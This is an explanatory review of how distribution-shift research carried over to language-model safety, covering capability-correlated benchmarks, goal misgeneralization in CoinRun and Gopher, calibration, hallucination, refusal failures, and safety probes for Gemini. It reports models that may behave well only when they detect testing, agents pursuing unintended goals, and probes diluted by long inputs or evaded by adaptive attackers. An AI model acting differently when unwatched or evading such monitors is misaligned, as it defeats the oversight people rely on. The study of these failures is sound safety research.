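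For language models, the researchers combined twelve ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most. For chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. For image models, they measured capability by ImageNet accuracy. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models tend to score as safer. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

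| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally hard photographs | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Small-perturbation attacks on images | Projected gradient descent | −41.8% |
| Calibration, by RMS error | ImageNet; MMLU (exam questions) | 15.2%; 20.1% |
| Calibration, by Brier score | ImageNet; MMLU | 98.5%; 95.5% |
| Language examples written or altered to fool models | ANLI; AdvGLUE; AdvGLUE++ | 81.5%; 65.5%; 45.8% |
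| Resistance to prompts that seek harmful answers | Three kinds of attack | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Agreement with human preferences | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 78.7%; 62.1% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Harmful or flattering behaviour | MACHIAVELLI; sycophancy test | −49.9%; −66.8% |
| Social bias | Three tests | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Questions used to study oversight | GPQA; QuALITY | 77.7%; 88.8% |
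| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | Three parts of WMDP | −87.5% to −81.1% |

The two calibration measures give opposite results because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A classifier that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. With no calibration error, the Brier score equals the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong, which is 0.24 for the first classifier and 0.09 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the second classifier scores better only because it is more accurate.

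The objection is strong for ImageNet-A but weak for small-perturbation attacks and RMS calibration error. Ren and colleagues did not test anomaly detection. They say that early work on corruptions proposed scores that control for capability, and that later researchers moved away from them. One such score is relative mCE, which subtracts a network's error on clean images.

A high correlation across models is also a poor guide to what a particular method achieves. Suppose that five networks have ordinary accuracies of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, and accuracies of 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% on foggy pictures, so the two are perfectly correlated. A new training method then adds eight percentage points to every network's accuracy on foggy pictures and leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. The correlation is still perfect, although the method has made all five networks more reliable. Effective robustness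 would reveal the gain, because it compares each network's accuracy on foggy pictures with what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

How much the objection matters also depends on the premises. A patient benefits from a more accurate scan whether the improvement came from a special method or a larger network. Whether progress is distinct from capability matters more to someone who thinks capability brings dangers of its own, as Ren and colleagues do when they point to the results on weapons knowledge. One part of their advice still applies to the everyday case, which is that a separate research programme to fix a fault may be a poor use of time if the next generation of models will remove it anyway.

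### Causes outside the model

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that lists of technical safety problems leave out much of how real accidents happen. In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Test software was expected to fail at times, but the human operator was looking at a phone, and managers rarely reviewed operators' behaviour, although they could. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

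The Board also investigated a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. It named the driver's overreliance on automation among the main causes. The driver could have taken over but did not understand the system's limits, and the car did not check well enough whether the driver was paying attention.

Their third case is a treatment adviser that a cancer centre in Texas built with IBM's Watson, spending $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so the system relied on guidelines and published studies. When a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers, the evidence included only four lung cancer patients, too few to alter the system's recommendations. The project ended before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

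Better technology may not be enough to prevent accidents, because people may watch for errors less closely as they become rarer. Suppose a car's vision fails 100 times in some period and the driver catches 90 of the failures, leaving 10 accidents. Engineers then halve the failures to 50. If the driver stays equally alert, there are 5 accidents, but if the driver comes to trust the car and catches only 70% of its failures, there are 15. Claim 5 therefore has to cover people as well as models.

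Raji and Dobbe re-examined safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight, but did not test distributional shift directly. Yet both crashes began when the software misread a scene, which is the kind of failure reliability research tries to prevent. Better perception, better supervision or a clearer warning might each have saved a life. The objection shows that a benchmark score is poor evidence that a whole system is safe, but not that work on the model is useless.

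Some robustness researchers had made a similar point. In his presidential address, Dietterich put human operator error first among five things a high-stakes system must withstand. He also opposed autonomous weapons until someone could guarantee the robustness of people and machines together. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that operators would ignore a detector that raised too many false alarms.

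*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the organisational argument. Drawing on past disasters, it holds that people can improve safety but never solve it, and recommends senior safety staff, rewards for employees who look for trouble, and critical reviews after accidents and near misses. Detecting near misses has also become part of technical research. Dietterich's *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), which reviews progress since his 2016 address, lists it alongside anomaly detection.

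## What language-model safety took from distribution-shift research

The classifiers in the nine cases mostly chose answers from fixed lists. Language models write free text, and as agents they can carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. Several ideas about distribution shift have carried over to these systems. Citations or shared authors document some of the connections, while others are only resemblances.

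### A competent agent with the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent after a distribution shift but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. This differs from a model simply doing its job badly on unfamiliar data. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

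In their main example, the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. During training the coin was always at the far right, so an agent that looked for the coin would have earned the same score as one that ran right. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. If it is on a ledge halfway along, an agent that looks for the coin still scores 10, but one that runs right may jump over it and score 0. The trained agents generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

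An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so its score overstates how well it pursues the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward was correct throughout, so this was not reward hacking. The training levels fitted more than one goal, just as the pictures of stars and moons fitted more than one rule. It can also be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave a high value to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running to the right all 114 times it got there.

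Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The levels already varied widely in other ways, but that variety did not help the agent distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. Let $\tau$ be the path an agent takes, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability if the agent is following fixed rules without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

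$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a small grid world, the test gave an agent that walked to the goal's old location a probability above 99.9% of pursuing a goal, and an agent that got stuck a probability of about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the world gets larger.

Reliability research had a documented influence on the paper, which cites the work on ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, shortcuts and underspecification, and acknowledges Dan Hendrycks's comments on a draft. But the idea also comes from online discussions since 2016 about trained systems that develop goals of their own.

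### The same failure in language models and robots

"Goal Misgeneralization" (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning. It describes the failure as a subproblem of robustness and cites the discussion of distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In one example, the researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about sums such as "j + o − 6". Each sum had exactly two unknown values, which the model had to ask for before answering. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question.

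Such a failure can be worse than confusion because the system is still competent. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always chose a bad order, the agent followed the guide and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its negative rewards.

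Plaut writes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that, to his knowledge, researchers have demonstrated goal misgeneralization only in video games. He overlooks the Gopher example, though that failure was mild because the model only asked an unnecessary question. Plaut is right that nobody seems to have studied the problem systematically in language models.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found a similar result in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Under two kinds of change that called for different behaviour, the models scored at least 42 percentage points lower than under familiar conditions, and their failures tended to follow behaviours from the training demonstrations. These results resemble goal misgeneralization, but the paper attributes them to instructions and scenes becoming bound to familiar movements. Two other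 publications have clearer citation links to goal-misgeneralization research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites both of the original papers, and *The Memory Trap* (2026), about language agents that overgeneralize from harmless interactions, cites Shah and colleagues.

### Asking for help in time

An agent that noticed the coin had moved could ask a supervisor what to do. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, using an agent trained on the moved coins as the supervisor. In one method, the agent asked for help when its highest action probability fell below a threshold. This is Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability applied to actions, but the paper does not cite them, so the connection is only a resemblance. Another method explicitly borrowed Deep SVDD, an established anomaly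 detector.

Every method did better than getting no help, but asking at random moments beat all the methods based on action probabilities and did about as well as the anomaly detector. The agent asked for help most often when it was already at the right-hand wall, and rarely when it reached the coin.

The agent's internal state seems to have contained no information about the coin. The researchers trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the game's images, and it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the agent's internal state. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, and seemed to respond to ledges rather than the coin. In training, the agent never had to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, so it had no need to represent the coin.

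Plaut, a co-author, describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the supervisor keeps control for the rest of the level. The two best methods were the action-probability threshold and asking for help with a fixed probability at each step. More elaborate detectors, including ensembles and Deep SVDD, did no better than giving the supervisor control of a random share of levels from the start.

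The heuristic works because the longer an agent runs, the more likely it is to have asked for help. If agents ask with a probability of 1% at each step, one that gets the coin in 50 steps has a 39% chance of having asked, while one still wandering after 300 steps has a 95% chance. Help therefore goes mostly to agents that are taking too long. This is good enough only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, help would often come too late.

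*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert across 19 environments. Again, no method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible results.

The theory is more encouraging. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can learn to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. But the proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, which the CoinRun detectors are far from able to do.

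### Calibration as a part of honesty

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) treated calibration as one part of honesty, along with truthfulness and self-knowledge. They argued that an honest system must first recognise what it does and does not know. The influence of earlier research shows in the paper's citations, which include Hendrycks and Gimpel and the studies by Guo, Ovadia, Minderer and their colleagues. It also shows in the paper's authorship, since Dario Amodei and Chris Olah had both co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

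The researchers tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

A model's confidence is harder to measure when it answers freely, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If a model asked to name the first US president gives "Washington" a probability of 50%, "George Washington" 30% and "Jefferson" 20%, its confidence that the answer is Washington is 80%, but neither wording's probability shows this. Kadavath and colleagues therefore had the model propose an answer, then estimate the probability that it was true. This worked fairly well, especially when the model was first shown several of its own attempts.

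They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before trying. A model trained this way on trivia could partly predict its success on arithmetic and programming, but its probabilities on those tasks were poorly calibrated. Image classifiers had shown the same loss of calibration under distribution shift.

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training, which often uses people's judgements of its answers and can damage calibration. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. Plaut and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. More capable pretrained models were better calibrated, but chat models were poorly calibrated at every level of ability.

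The probabilities of chat models still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and helped more in more capable models, so post-training distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it. For example, a model that is 90% confident whenever it is right and 80% confident whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, but rejecting every answer below 85% confidence would catch all its mistakes.

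Some of the calibration lost in post-training is easy to restore. Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature, the remedy Guo and colleagues had recommended, made post-trained models fairly well calibrated on several tests. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which cites Guo and colleagues, uses the pretrained model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version. It warns that better calibration may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

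### Why models guess

A well-calibrated language model can still invent facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well can be expected to invent facts sometimes, even under ideal conditions, and that post-training reduces these inventions but makes calibration somewhat worse.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explain such errors by comparing writing with classification. Suppose a pretrained model has to sort statements into valid ones and errors, with equal numbers of each. Roughly,

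$$\text{error rate in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}$$

A model cannot infer a stranger's birthday from its training data, so it cannot tell true birthdays from false ones and will write some false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could teach models to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. Model A declines to answer the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets ten of them right. Under ordinary grading, B wins by 70 points to 60. If each wrong answer lost a point, B's 30 mistakes would reduce its score to 40, and A would win. With this penalty, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues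 recommend changing how the main benchmarks are scored, since a few extra tests for invented facts would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

This paper cites calibration research by Kadavath and colleagues, but its link to that research is partly indirect because its argument relies mainly on learning theory.

The independent tester Artificial Analysis uses a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, to measure how often models guess. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. By this measure, Model A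 would score 0% and Model B 100%. A low rate does not mean a model knows much, because one that declined every question would also score 0%. The test resembles older work on classifiers that can decline to answer.

### Requests that safety training did not cover

Post-training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, using a limited set of examples. A model could fit those examples by learning to refuse harmful requests in general, or to refuse only those that resemble the examples. Both rules fit the training data, but they may give different results when a request has an unfamiliar subject or an unusual form. People also search for inputs on which refusals fail. Plaut presents such failures as a kind of distribution shift and cites the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues as a precedent.

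It is harder to show that a particular failure has this cause. InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned from mostly innocent questions to be informative, whatever the request. But OpenAI had told the people who judged the model's answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such advice. In that case, the training itself would explain the answer, without any distribution shift.

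A model may also behave differently in tests and in use if it detects signs that it is being tested. Plaut treats the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a distribution shift, because a model that behaves well only under supervision could pass its tests and then misbehave. If a model can often distinguish tests from use, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

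### Probes that failed on long inputs

Developers also use separate classifiers to detect harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). Probes need little extra computation because the model computes these numbers anyway.

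A simple probe multiplies the activations $x_j$ of each token by learned weights $w$ and averages the results over all $n$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose the probe flags any input whose average token score is above zero. A request with 10 tokens that score +5 and 40 that score −1 averages +0.2, so the probe flags it. If the same 10 tokens appear in a 10,000-token document where the rest score −1, the average is −0.99 and the probe misses them.

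Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short inputs because long ones would have cost more than ten times as much. Existing probe designs trained this way did poorly on long inputs. The new designs use the highest-scoring token, or the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, so that harmless text cannot dilute the signal. This solved most of the problem with length, but good performance on other shifts also required varied training data. The methods only partly solved shifts to conversations with several turns, and they did little to stop attackers who adapted to the probes.

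The researchers also combined a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of inputs, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the uncertainty in this result was wide. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. The paper's link to earlier work is Rohin Shah, a co-author who also co-wrote the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization.

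### Drift in what people ask

Users' prompts also change over time and differ between groups. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied these differences using WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. Their paper draws on earlier robustness research, citing two studies by Hendrycks and colleagues.

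Researchers trained 81 versions of three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts from particular periods, places or groups of users. In 192 settings, they compared a model whose training prompts came from a different source than the test prompts with one whose training prompts matched the test. Another language model judged which answer was better. On average, the mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons, and 88% when the training and test prompts came from different groups of users.

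These figures are the percentage of comparisons a model lost, not falls in accuracy. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so losing 73% is a clear disadvantage, but it does not show how much worse the losing answers were. In one example, a model trained on the earliest prompts lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from several months later and tied 15%. The results are most relevant to small, specialised models, and larger assistants trained on more varied data may be less sensitive to distribution shift.

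Standard corrections for distribution shift may miss part of it because, as Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026), reweighting can adjust only for differences that a model can represent. Suppose "not bad" is praise 90% of the time in one group's reviews and 50% of the time in another's. If the first group's share of the reviews falls from 80% to 20%, the chance that the phrase is praise falls from 82% to 58%. A model that sees only the text cannot correct for this, because the words have not changed. Lin and colleagues calculate how large the error could be, but the answer depends on an assumption about how strongly the missing information matters. Their method builds on older statistical work on reweighting, including work that Lipton co-wrote, which is a documented link to distribution-shift research.

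### Agents with unfamiliar tools

An agent's reliability depends on every step of a task. If each step has a 95% chance of success and the agent can't correct mistakes, it completes a 12-step task 54% of the time and a 32-step task 19% of the time.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested an agent on unfamiliar tools, in tasks that averaged 12.4 turns and ran up to 32. A second program, the critic, looked for cases in which the agent chose the wrong tool or supplied details it had no basis for. The critic still detected these errors accurately, which can prevent harm, but the agent completed only about 2% of the tasks with or without it. Only 27% of the failed attempts contained such an error, and detecting it could not give the agent an ability it lacked. In many of the other failed attempts, the agent made badly formed requests, invented tools or refused to take a necessary step.

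Stopping may then be the best option. Plaut describes a 2025 study in which Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks. A language model rated each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Detailed instructions to quit in risky situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Only telling the models that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The study did not include a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not be what raised the safety scores. Quitting a risky task is similar to a classifier declining doubtful inputs, and Plaut links it directly to his work on the probabilities of chat models.

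### What did not carry over

Researchers studying image classifiers usually knew the training distribution, because anyone could download CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The text used to pretrain language models is vast and often secret, so outsiders cannot reliably tell which prompts are unfamiliar to a model. Language models also have more than one training distribution. Plaut notes that a prompt unlike anything in post-training may still resemble something in pretraining.

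Fixed labels are also less common. A picture of a coyote shows a coyote whoever sends it, but a request to find weaknesses in a program may come from a criminal or from someone trying to protect it. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests in this area closely resemble valuable defensive ones. A developer has to decide which requests to allow, and a classifier trained on one policy may mislabel requests after the policy changes.

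Many requests have no single right answer, so most of the clear results on calibration come from multiple-choice questions, which Plaut acknowledges do not reflect how people use language models. To judge open-ended answers and agents' actions, researchers often use another language model, which may also be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.
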